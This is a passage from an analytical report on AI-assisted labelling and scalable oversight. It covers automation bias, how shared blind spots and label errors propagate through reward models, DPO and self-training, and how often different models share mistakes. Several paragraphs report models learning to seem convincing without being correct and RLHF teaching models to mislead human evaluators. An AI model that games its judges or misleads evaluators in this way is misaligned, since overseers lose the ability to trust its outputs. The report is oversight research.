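Help could also make a labeller better at catching the errors that the assistant misses. If critiques let her deal with the obvious faults in 10 minutes of a 40-minute review, she has half an hour for the rest. If she then caught half of the unflagged errors in the earlier example instead of 30 per cent, 47.5 blind-spot errors would remain, compared with 70 without help, and premise 3 would be false.

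Some mammography studies found large overall gains from detection software. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists identified 42.1 per cent of cancers with the software and 32.2 per cent without it. They also asked for further tests in 23.9 per cent of the cases without cancer when they used the software, up from 16.9 per cent. These totals don't show whether the radiologists used any time it saved to look harder at the unmarked areas, or whether they mostly followed its marks.

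The labelling experiments give little sign that people use the saved time to look for problems the assistant has not mentioned. Labellers in the Saunders experiment could take as long as they liked, and those with help took slightly longer because they wrote more critiques. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT rarely added comments. A developer might get a different result by telling labellers to look for unmentioned problems and paying them for the time, but neither experiment tested this.

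### Judging before seeing the help

One safeguard is to have people make their own judgment first. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (2009), the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to read digital mammograms before they see the software's marks, and forbids them to disregard a finding because the software left it unmarked. The first rule guards against ending the search early, and the second guards against changing one's mind because a mark is missing.

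Telling people to look for themselves first may not be enough. Readers in the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues were told to examine the films in the normal way before turning to the software's output, yet they still did poorly on cancers the software hadn't marked. A stricter design hides the software's marks at first. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes a small study suggesting that this could improve performance.

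In assisted labelling, the labeller could write down her objections before the assistant's critique appears. The developer would then know what she had caught alone, and could see each time she withdrew a correct objection that the assistant had not raised. If she kept her first objections unless she found a specific reason to drop them, the assistant's silence would do no harm. But she would have to do a full review without help every time, so the assistant would save her little work.

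Requiring explicit approval takes less work but is less promising. In the experiment by Berzak and colleagues, every word had a special sign that the annotator had to remove to approve the parser's analysis, which was meant to stop people from approving it without looking. The annotators still accepted many analyses that the judges considered worse than the human version.

Labellers who judge first may also keep their first verdict when the assistant correctly flags an error, especially one that is hard to see. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, doctors examined chest X-rays first without software and then with it. They accepted the software's finding for 67 per cent of the abnormalities they had initially missed. The rate was 74 per cent for abnormalities that were easy to see and 55 per cent for those that were hard to see.

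## What training on assisted labels does to the model

Some errors get past both the assistant and the labeller, and a few of the resulting labels favour the flawed answer. Developers always train on imperfect labels, and their models usually improve anyway. Whether a particular error survives training depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the wrong labels occur on the same kind of item and err in the same direction.

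### One error rate, two outcomes

Suppose a reward model learns from many pairs of answers. Each pair has one correct and one flawed answer, and the two are otherwise equally good. If a share s of the labels favours the flawed answer, the Bradley-Terry formula given earlier fits the labels best when

r(flawed) − r(correct) = ln(s / (1 − s))

If labellers pick the wrong answer at random in 30 per cent of pairs, the reward model still scores the correct answer higher, but the errors reduce its lead to ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. If 70 per cent of the labels on one kind of item favour the flawed answer, the reward model scores that answer 0.85 points higher instead. At 50 per cent, it scores both answers equally and learns nothing about the flaw.

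Which case applies can't be determined from the overall error rate. If a tenth of the items in a data set fall in a blind spot, and 70 per cent of the labels on those items are wrong but only 10 per cent of the labels on the rest, then 16 per cent of all labels are wrong. That is about half the rate in the random case, yet most labels on the blind-spot items favour the flaw.

As with majority votes among programs, collecting more labels helps only if most labellers get the item right. Among 11 independent labellers, a majority will choose the flawed answer about 8 per cent of the time if each has a 30 per cent chance of doing so, and about 92 per cent if each has a 70 per cent chance.

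Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for models that label their own work by voting. The model answers a question many times, and its most common answer becomes the label. With two possible answers and 65 independent attempts, a model that is right in 70 per cent of attempts on average has less than a 0.6 per cent chance of producing a wrong label, by their bound. If it is right in only 30 per cent, that chance is at least 99.4 per cent. A developer generally can't tell these cases apart without outside information, because the attempts agree equally often in both.

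### From scores to behaviour

Training usually limits how far a model may move in pursuit of a high score. The developer maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, often the one that training started from. A larger β makes the same movement more costly. At the optimum, each answer's original probability grows or shrinks in proportion to e^(r/β). For a flawed and a correct answer to the same question, this means

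new odds of the flawed answer = old odds × exp(Δr/β)

where Δr is the flawed answer's lead in score. DPO reaches the same odds without a separate reward model, because it fits the Bradley-Terry formula directly to the changes in the two answers' probabilities.

The table applies this with β = 1 to a model that initially gives the flawed answer 20 per cent of the time. The rows for 45 and 57 per cent use the earlier example of 100 pairs, where the assistant either did not mention the error or also criticised correct answers.

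| Labels favouring the flawed answer | Its lead in score | Change in its odds per round | Change after three rounds | Flawed answers after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | × 0.43 | × 0.08 | 2% |
| 45% | −0.20 | × 0.82 | × 0.55 | 12% |
| 50% | 0 | × 1 | × 1 | 20% |
| 57% | 0.28 | × 1.33 | × 2.33 | 37% |
| 70% | 0.85 | × 2.33 | × 12.7 | 76% |

These figures hold if training reaches the exact optimum, the labels split the same way in every round, and each round starts from the last round's model and uses it as the new reference. If the developer goes back to the original model each time, labels that split 70/30 multiply the odds by 2.33 in the first round, and further rounds don't change them.

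The value of β matters even more. At β = 0.1, a common setting in DPO, one round at the optimum would multiply the odds by about 4,800. Real training stops well short of that, so the formula predicts the direction of change better than its size.

The split of labels may also change. Once 95 per cent of a model's answers contain the flaw, fewer than one in ten random pairs compares a flawed answer with a correct one, so new labels contain little information about the flaw. A labeller who keeps seeing the same odd claim may also eventually look it up, and would then start to prefer answers without it.

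Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave small models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then used DPO in repeated rounds to train them to prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's. The trait often grew from round to round, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous round's model, but it mostly didn't grow when each round restarted from the original model.

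The trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs with ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own documents and a restart each time. The results fit the arithmetic, but they concern manner and outlook rather than factual errors. The labels also always favoured the latest model, which is a more extreme split than any in the table.

### Rewards for single answers

Many developers reward answers one at a time instead of comparing them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what errors in such rewards do under a widely used method that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. They define

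J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

If p is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, then in their simplified model

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards. Only the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and errors in the reward merely slow this down. If J is zero nothing changes on average, and if it is negative wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues confirmed the turning point by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a small model that was learning to write Python.

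When an assistant has a blind spot, J (the share of errors it flags minus the share of correct answers it flags) can be very close to zero. Suppose its verdict is the reward and it flags 5 per cent of blind-spot errors. If it flags no correct answers, J is 0.05 and the errors should slowly disappear. If it flags more than 5 per cent of correct answers, J is negative and the errors should spread.

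Even the favourable case may not help much in practice. The assistant flags 80 per cent of slips, so J for slips would be 0.8 if it made no false criticisms. The model of Rad and colleagues implies that, late in training, blind-spot errors take about four times as long as slips to fall to the same low level. Blind-spot errors are therefore more likely to remain when developers stop training.

Automatic tests that accept some wrong programs are a real example of a positive J. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that, during training, the share of wrongly accepted programs drifted down in one model family and stayed flat in two others. But the averages hid tasks where much of the undeserved reward went to real bugs.

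### Models that learn from their own verdicts

Pseudo-labeling is an old technique in machine learning in which a classifier labels new examples and then trains on those labels. If some of the labels are wrong, training on them makes the classifier more confident in its mistakes, a problem known as confirmation bias.

In 1998, Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed *co-training*, in which two classifiers use different views of the data and label examples for each other. One might use the words on a web page and the other the words in links to that page. Their analysis requires each view to be sufficient for the task, and the two views to be independent given the true label. An assistant that is a copy of the model being trained and reads the same text does not provide a second view in this sense.

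*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar problem in language models. Training on self-assigned rewards often collapses when the rewards come from a single view of the data. Drawing them from more than one view made training stable.

Zhou (2026) ran the experiment closest to premise 4, in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics questions, judged its answers without seeing the solutions, and learned by DPO to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, so that it had many errors to learn from. After two rounds, the model accepted 94 per cent of its answers, up from 72 per cent, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent.

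Training hardly changed the number of wrong answers, but the model accepted more of them. Of every 1,000 answers, the wrong ones it rejected fell from about 276 to 75, while the wrong ones it accepted rose from about 515 to 723. The accepted ones were shorter and neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

Zhou also checked whether the judge had become more lenient. When a frozen copy of the original model judged the answers, it accepted 65 per cent of the wrong answers from early in training and 89 per cent of those from later, so the answers themselves had changed. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the correct solution, the acceptance rate did not rise faster than accuracy.

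This also shows why treating J as fixed is risky. The judge's J on the full test set fell from 0.31 to 0.06 as the model learned to write answers the judge accepted. J remained positive, so under the simplified theory accuracy should still have improved slowly, but it did not.

The effect was much smaller when the model made fewer errors. With normal reasoning, accuracy started at 84 per cent, and after training the share of answers the model accepted was only about 9 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. With Google's Gemma as both model and judge, acceptance rose significantly in three of five runs. The models were small, each task had one right answer, and no person checked the labels.

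People can be misled in a similar way. Zhou cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators. The models became more convincing without becoming more correct. The evaluators had no assisting model, so shared blind spots between models cannot explain the result. An assisting model would have reduced the problem if it had caught the misleading answers, but not if it had accepted them.

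### Wrong answers that win the vote

A model can also train on its own majority vote. Training rewards only the most common answer to each question, which makes that answer more common in the next round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a common wrong answer can reinforce itself this way, and reports that wrong majorities become much more frequent as questions get harder.

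*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked performance on individual mathematics problems through this kind of training. Across three models, performance got worse on 21.6 per cent of problems, while the models learned to solve only 0.7 per cent that they couldn't solve before. On one benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent even though the model got worse on more than half of the problems. The gains came mostly from more reliably solving problems that it could already solve some of the time.

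On the problems that Llama got worse at or never learned to solve, the correct answer at first won about 58 per cent of the votes. By the last third of training it almost never won. Training had turned an error that began as one of several competing answers into something like a blind spot, where the model settled on the wrong answer and its votes no longer showed any sign of doubt. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, got worse on fewer than 1 per cent of problems on the same benchmark.

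Wrong labels may not explain all of this damage. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on its own solutions and tested it on 1,163 problems of medium difficulty. When they kept the solutions that agreed with a majority vote, the model lost 88 problems that it had solved before. When they kept only solutions with the correct final answer, it lost 106. Measurement noise alone would account for about 8. The losses were about as large with correct labels as with the model's own votes, so a count of lost problems alone cannot show that wrong labels caused them.

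Xu and colleagues also found that such counts can mislead. When they tested the same untrained model twice, with one answer per problem, it appeared to lose nine problems and gain six. Lin and colleagues reduced this noise by using several answers per problem, but in the part of their analysis that produced these figures, they did not compare their losses with those from training on correct labels.

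Longer training can also break a model in ways that have little to do with blind spots. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes runs in which the self-assigned reward suddenly jumped while accuracy on new questions collapsed. The model had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right.

In one of Xu's runs, the majority vote's accuracy rose from 77.9 to 85.1 per cent while the model was breaking down into endless repetition. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) likewise concludes that optimisation dynamics alone can make a model worse during self-training, without a faulty reward model.

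Sun and colleagues model self-training as a process that levels off rather than collapses. In their account, a model improves quickly while it is much better at checking answers than at producing them, and more slowly as that gap closes. A larger initial gap leads to a better final result, and verdicts from an outside model can raise the limit at any stage. But they measure improvement using the model's uncertainty, so a model that became more certain of a blind-spot error would appear to have improved.

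### When a model outgrows its labels

The main reply to premise 4 is that a model doesn't have to copy its labels. In the earlier example, 16 per cent of labels are wrong, and the error rate is highest on the tenth of items that fall in a blind spot. If the reward model can't distinguish those items from the rest, it fits one rule to all of them. Correct answers win 84 per cent of all comparisons, so the reward model scores them ln(0.84/0.16), or 1.66 points, higher, even on the items where most labels favour the flaw. Training would then correct the errors that those labels reward. If the reward model can distinguish the blind-spot items, it can learn the exception and score the flawed answers 0.85 points higher on them.

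A reward model built from the trained model may also share the blind spot. It might learn the right rule, which is to prefer the summary whose dates match the article, but misread the awkward sentence about the bridge and so score the summary with "March" higher. Good labels on easy articles don't help if the reward model can't tell which summary is right.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models often ended up more accurate than their supervisors. A strong model trained this way can also learn to imitate its supervisor's errors. To counter this, they used a training objective that lets the strong model keep its own confident predictions when these conflict with the labels. This helps when those predictions are right, but it would reinforce a blind-spot error that the strong model makes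 with confidence.

Goel and colleagues used this setup to test when students gain most. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1 per cent to 82.5 per cent, while the supervisors were right 79.2 per cent of the time. Training on correct labels would have brought the students to 86.3 per cent.

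Much of the link between dissimilar mistakes and larger gains reflects differences in accuracy, because a supervisor that is much better than the student has more to teach it and also makes different mistakes. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation between CAPA and the gain weakened from −0.85 to −0.35, though it was still statistically significant.

They then split the test questions by whether the supervisor was right and whether a version of each student trained on correct labels was right. On questions that only the version trained on correct labels got right, the students trained on the supervisor's labels were right 71.9 per cent of the time. They mostly didn't repeat the supervisor's mistakes, because they already had the knowledge they needed. On questions that only the supervisor got right, they were right 42.2 per cent of the time, so they had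 also learned some things that training on correct labels had not brought out.

A shared blind spot concerns the questions that both the supervisor and the student get wrong. On these questions, the supervisor has no correct answer to pass on, and even training on correct labels did not get the student to answer correctly. The experiment therefore suggests that a model is most likely to outgrow wrong labels on questions where it has knowledge it isn't using, and least likely to do so where it lacks the knowledge.

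The supervisors were also weaker models rather than near-copies of the students, and no human labellers took part. The other training experiments use verdicts from models, votes, tests or unaided people, so they also don't show whether blind-spot errors pass through assisted human labels into a trained model.

Better labels may not be enough if the model hardly ever produces a correct answer to label. Xu and colleagues examined 22 competition problems that Qwen3-8B had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Training the model on its own solutions improved its results on no more than two problems in any run, even when only solutions with the correct final answer were kept. Training it on solutions written by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, improved its results on 8 to 11. On the ten problems that Qwen had never solved, the difference was too small to be conclusive.

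A labeller who compares two of the trained model's answers faces the same limit. If both summaries date the reopening to March instead of May, she may notice the error, but choosing either one won't teach the model to write "May".

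## How often different models make the same mistakes

If the trained model always misreads the awkward sentence about the bridge, the developer could use an assistant from another company, but this helps only if that assistant reads the sentence correctly. Most evidence on how often models share mistakes comes from exam-style questions.

### Two leaderboards and a set of résumés

Kim and colleagues collected models' answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard provided answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM provided answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. For every pair of models, the team calculated how often the two chose the same answer on questions both got wrong.

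On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. On HELM, the figures were 60 per cent and 33 per cent. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM gave the same wrong answer more often than they would have by chance.

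The team also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and rated 450 of the combinations by hand. For an average pair of models from different companies, the two models' differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This figure is harder to interpret, because an odd human rating makes both models look wrong in the same direction. Even if the human and the models all made independent errors of the same average size, the correlation would be 0.5.

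### What a shared origin adds

Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how much each trait of a pair of models adds to their agreement when both are wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the predicted agreement is 0.40 for two average models with different developers and architectures. A shared developer adds 0.066, and a shared architecture adds 0.076. On HELM, the baseline is 0.60, and a shared developer adds only 0.022. Most of the agreement is therefore also present between models with no known connection.

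These averages are a poor guide to models built from the same weights, because the regression has no separate term for them. On HELM, a Llama vision model and the text-only model it was probably built on chose the same wrong option 97 per cent of the time. A developer that uses an earlier version of the trained model as its assistant may be closer to that case than to the average for models from the same company.

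Agreement also rises with accuracy. For two models from different companies on HELM, the regression predicts agreement of 0.52 if both are one standard deviation less accurate than average, and 0.74 if both are one standard deviation more accurate. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the corresponding figures are 0.39 and 0.45. The regression there also predicts higher agreement between two very weak models, so part of the effect comes from the models having similar accuracy rather than high accuracy.

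A developer choosing an assistant would want to know what share of the trained model's errors the other model would repeat. The agreement rates above leave out questions that only one model got wrong, but the team also reports how often two models match when at least one is wrong. If A is the first rate, E the second, and the two models are equally accurate, then

share of errors repeated = 2 / (1/A + 1/E)

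The table applies this formula to the rates the regressions predict for average models. The last column is approximate because the formula is exact only for a single pair.

| Pair of models | Match when both are wrong | Match when at least one is wrong | One model's errors that the other repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, unrelated | 40% | 24% | 30% |
| Hugging Face, same company and architecture | 54% | 39% | 46% |
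| HELM, different companies | 60% | 24% | 34% |
| HELM, same company | 62% | 27% | 37% |

An unrelated model of equal accuracy would therefore repeat about a third of another model's errors, much less than one might infer from the 60 per cent figure on HELM. A related model would repeat more, up to nearly half on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

### When a model's answers become the key

Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. They used the most accurate model from each company or architecture as the judge. Each judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and scored more accurate models too low.

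In the earlier example of 100 questions, the trained model gets 80 right and the assistant 60. They are both right on 55 and choose the same wrong option on 12, so their answers match on 67. Grading either model against the other's answers therefore gives a score of 67, which overstates the assistant's accuracy and understates the trained model's. If their errors were independent and their wrong choices random, their answers would match on only about 51 questions, and this grading would understate the assistant's accuracy as well.

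Shared errors also make such a judge a weaker source of rewards. If answers are rewarded when they match the assistant's, 55 of the trained model's 80 correct answers earn a reward, and so do 12 of its 20 wrong ones. J, the share of correct answers rewarded minus the share of wrong answers rewarded, is about 0.09. It would be about 0.47 if the assistant were equally accurate but the two models' errors were independent. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, training removes errors very slowly when J is this close to zero.

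### The trend across developers

Goel and colleagues looked for a similar trend in 130 models from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so similarity among one developer's models could not produce the result. They measured similarity with CAPA, which adjusts agreement for the models' accuracy.

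CAPA rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro, a large set of difficult exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. This held in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most of the reasoning tasks, which had at most 250 questions each. Error consistency also rose with accuracy. A measure that compares the models' probabilities without adjusting for accuracy varied widely and showed no trend, so the result depends somewhat on the measure.

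Both studies use answers from the Hugging Face leaderboard, so they don't independently confirm each other. HELM provides additional support, and shared mistakes rise more steeply with accuracy there.

### Why unrelated models might converge

Training on shared web text is an obvious possible cause. The high agreement between models from different companies fits this explanation, but neither team compared models trained on separate collections of text, which would test it more directly.

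Developers may also train on text written by other companies' models. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to rule out the effects of a company training on its own models' text. Their comparison does not rule out copying between companies, which is one possible explanation for the near-identical errors of the Google and Writer models.

The team also has more direct evidence on later training. They compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with each other, and instruction-following models with each other. Similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among the instruction-following models. They suggest this may be because developers use similar instruction data, but they did not test this by varying the data.

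The team also tested whether a different architecture would make models less likely to share mistakes. Most language models are transformers, but one of the Falcon models uses the Mamba architecture instead. Among instruction-following models of similar accuracy, Falcon's transformer had a CAPA of 0.17 with a Llama model and 0.16 with a Mistral model. For Falcon's Mamba model, the figures were 0.07 and 0.06.

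The two Falcon models had a CAPA of 0.11 with each other, and the team concluded that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. But in the same results, the Mamba model was less similar to the outside models than Falcon's transformer was. Because the comparison included only one developer's Mamba models, it can't show whether architecture caused that difference.

Kim and colleagues suggest that shared errors could also arise because capable models develop similar internal representations, even when their developers work separately. Both teams cite research that found such similarities, but neither tested whether the models with the most similar representations share the most errors.

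The cause of shared mistakes matters when a developer chooses an assistant. Training the assistant on different instructions might help if the mistakes come from similar instruction data, but if they come from web text, another company's model may have learned them too.

### Wrong answer keys

Some shared errors on the leaderboard are cases where both models gave the correct answer but the answer key was wrong. This affects strong models most, because they make fewer real errors, so wrong keys account for a larger share of their recorded errors.

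Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys, and every model answers those 30 correctly. The models are then all marked wrong for giving the same answers. Two weak models are also both wrong on 300 other questions and choose the same wrong option on 120 of them, so their recorded agreement is 150 out of 330, or 45 per cent. Two strong models are both wrong on only 30 other questions and match on 12, so their recorded agreement is 42 out of 60, or 70 per cent. Both pairs match on 40 per cent of the questions they really get wrong together, but the wrong keys make the strong models appear much more alike.

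Recent corrections of test labels show that this problem is real. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), experts reviewed disputed labels in a test of identifying a word's meaning in a sentence. On the 211 items whose label changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5. But the items were chosen for review because models' answers differed from the original labels, so the process would tend to miss wrong labels that matched the models' answers.

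*HLE-Verified* (2026) found a similar effect on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. Eight models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on faulty items after those items were corrected. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used patterns in models' responses to find suspicious items across benchmarks. Of the flagged items, 81 per cent had a wrong label or no objectively correct answer, compared with 3 per cent of unflagged items.

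Kim et al. and Goel et al. both used the leaderboards' own answer keys, so their results don't show how much of the rise with accuracy would remain after corrections like these.

### Tempting options and favourite letters

Models may also choose the same wrong option because it is more plausible than the others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct, and that more accurate models may be more likely to choose them. Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models changed little with question difficulty, rising slightly on the hardest questions. But a question can be hard either because one wrong option is tempting or because all the options look equally likely, so comparing similarity across difficulty levels does not rule out this explanation.

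Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models, including GPT-5.6, questions from ten benchmarks and collected five answers to each. To adjust for tempting wrong answers, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often each pair's wrong answers would match anyway. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, average scores still ranged from 0.09 to 0.17, depending on how similarly the models wrote.

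The study compared two models' writing by testing how well a compression program could use patterns in one model's text to shorten the other's, after adjusting for which characters the texts contained. By this measure, the least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers did not predict shared errors in the same way. The study did not test whether choosing models that write differently improves checking.

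Some of the remaining agreement may come from difficult questions, because the adjustment uses each model's overall error rate rather than a rate for each question. Adjusting for tempting wrong answers helps show whether two models are unusually alike. But a developer choosing an assistant should count agreement on those answers too, because the assistant can still miss an error that every model tends to make.

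Two models that both favour "B" when guessing can choose the same wrong answer without sharing a false belief. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined whether 24 models' errors formed groups of related questions, as they would if the models lacked the same knowledge. When Ali rotated the answer options, the largest pattern beyond overall skill followed the answer letter, and it depended mainly on one small model. Ali did not measure how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer.

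### Code, estimates and forecasts

Multiple-choice tests offer only a few wrong answers, so models are more likely to pick the same one. Programs can fail in many more ways. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) adapted Knight and Leveson's approach to 12 language models. The models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic checks, then compared which tests the remaining programs failed.

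If one program fails four of ten tests and another fails five, they would share two failures on average by chance. Sharing four would be about 2.4 standard deviations above that. The average pair of programs was 2.0 standard deviations above chance, and 65.9 per cent of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts. For extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed, 71.8 per cent of pairs did.

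When five programs from the same model voted on the output, they achieved 24 per cent of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. Groups that included at least two models achieved 44 per cent, so mixing models clearly helped, but programs from different models were still far from independent.

Stronger models' mistakes overlapped less with those of other models, the opposite of the trend on multiple-choice tests. This may be because weak models share simple mistakes that stronger ones avoid. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran too slowly, while the strongest models did not make that mistake. The study did not include the largest frontier models, so the trend might not continue among them.

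Programs that fail different tests can also share a misconception. On another problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. An assistant with the same misconception might approve all of these programs, even if its own program failed different tests.

Different models' errors also overlap substantially on open-ended numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.37 to 0.60 between errors in single estimates from different models across four data sets. In the main data set, where the correlation was 0.59, averaging 30 such estimates would be worth about as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not measurably more similar between models from the same family, though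 all 15 models were small.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. But forecasting errors can be highly correlated even among sensible forecasters who work separately, because an event that nobody could have foreseen produces an error in every forecast.

Other results suggest that some pairs of models differ more. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. But its measure, "fidelity deviation", does not count wrong answers. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which used 500 calculation prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54 with most other models, which is lower than typical.

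*FrontierOR* (2026) examined programs that newer models wrote for large optimisation problems. Claude Opus 4.6 most often made errors in stating the problem's constraints, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 most often made errors in the programming itself. So two models from the same developer can differ in their most common errors. These results don't show whether the models failed on the same problems, so they don't establish how often the strongest recent models share errors in long pieces of work.

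### From the same answer to a missed error

How much agreement on answers matters depends on how the assistant treats the errors that it would have made itself. Let m be the share of the trained model's errors that the assistant would repeat, u the chance that it accepts one of those, and v the chance that it accepts one of the others. Its miss rate is then

a = m × u + (1 − m) × v

The judges in Kim and colleagues' study accept an answer only if it matches their own, so u is 1, v is 0 and the miss rate equals m. Suppose instead that an assistant reads the answer and looks for flaws, and that u is 0.9 and v is 0.3. With the Hugging Face estimates of m from the table, an unrelated assistant would miss 48 per cent of the errors, and one from the same company with the same architecture would miss 58 per cent. If u and v were equal, the miss rate would not depend on how often the two models gave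 the same wrong answer.

The experiments on self-checking suggest that u is usually higher than v. In Jin and colleagues' study of medical images, models were more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors by other models. This fits with Goel and colleagues' finding that judges reading free-text answers favoured models similar to themselves. But the medical models were small, and which errors a judge would flag can't be inferred from the higher marks it gives.

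The leaderboards also do not separate slips from blind-spot errors. Two models may give the same wrong answer because both made a slip that either would catch if it checked, or because neither can recognise the error. Tieman and Markou collected five answers per question, which could help to identify errors that both models make every time, but their measure combines these with occasional ones. Even when both models always make an error, only a direct test would show whether the assistant flags it.

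## What a different assistant, or several, would catch

A direct test has models check one another's answers to questions with known solutions. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, ran such a test with 37 open models from seven families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The questions came from nine benchmarks and ranged from Sudoku and school mathematics to factual recall. A solver model answered each question, and a verifier model reasoned about the answer before judging it correct or incorrect. The verifier could be the solver itself, another model from the same family, or a model from a different family.

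### One checker from another family

The team's main measure, *verifier gain*, is the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so the gain is how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept answering until the verifier accepted something. If a solver gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the verifier accepts 54 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones, precision is 54/74, or 73 per cent, and the gain is 13 percentage points. If the verifier accepted only 8 of the wrong answers, the gain would be 27 points.

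If q is the solver's accuracy, T the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and a its miss rate, the definition becomes

gain = q(1 − q)(T − a) / (qT + (1 − q)a)

The difference T − a is the J in Rad and colleagues' theory, so a verifier with no gain would also be useless as a source of rewards. The gain also depends on the solver's accuracy, which makes gains hard to compare across solvers.

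Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from related models, and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Better solvers did not improve their own answers more than weaker solvers did. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. In two Qwen families, training for reasoning strengthened this pattern.

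For 12 of the models, Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the text of the solver's solutions was to the text of the verifier's. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar. Across families, the gain fell significantly as similarity increased. This is what premise 2 predicts, and it suggests that a developer should consider how an assistant works through problems as well as who made it.

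Differences in solver strength may be a simpler explanation for part of another family's advantage. The cross-family figures average over weak and strong solvers, and a strong verifier will catch a weak solver's errors more easily than its own. Some solvers had also checked their work before verification. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Another round of self-checking gave Qwen3 and DeepSeek almost no gain, as one would expect if they had already corrected most of their errors.

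Gains were also larger on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where an assistant from another family helps only if it has information that the trained model lacks.

Goel and colleagues found that judges favour similar models when marking free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model 41 per cent. After the team adjusted for accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received was 0.60 to 0.65 for five of the nine judges. It was 0.35 to 0.45 for the other four, which were three Qwen and Llama judges with at least 70 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. The preference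 was present in all nine judges but weaker in most of the larger ones.

The stronger verifiers gained most from checking other families, despite evidence that strong models from different developers increasingly make the same mistakes. These findings are compatible because a strong verifier can miss fewer errors overall while the errors it still misses overlap more with those of other strong models. The averages in the verifier study also include many weak solvers, whereas a frontier developer needs a checker for a strong one. Since verifiers gain less from checking solvers that resemble them, a checker from another family should help frontier developers less if strong models keep converging.

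### A weaker assistant with different gaps

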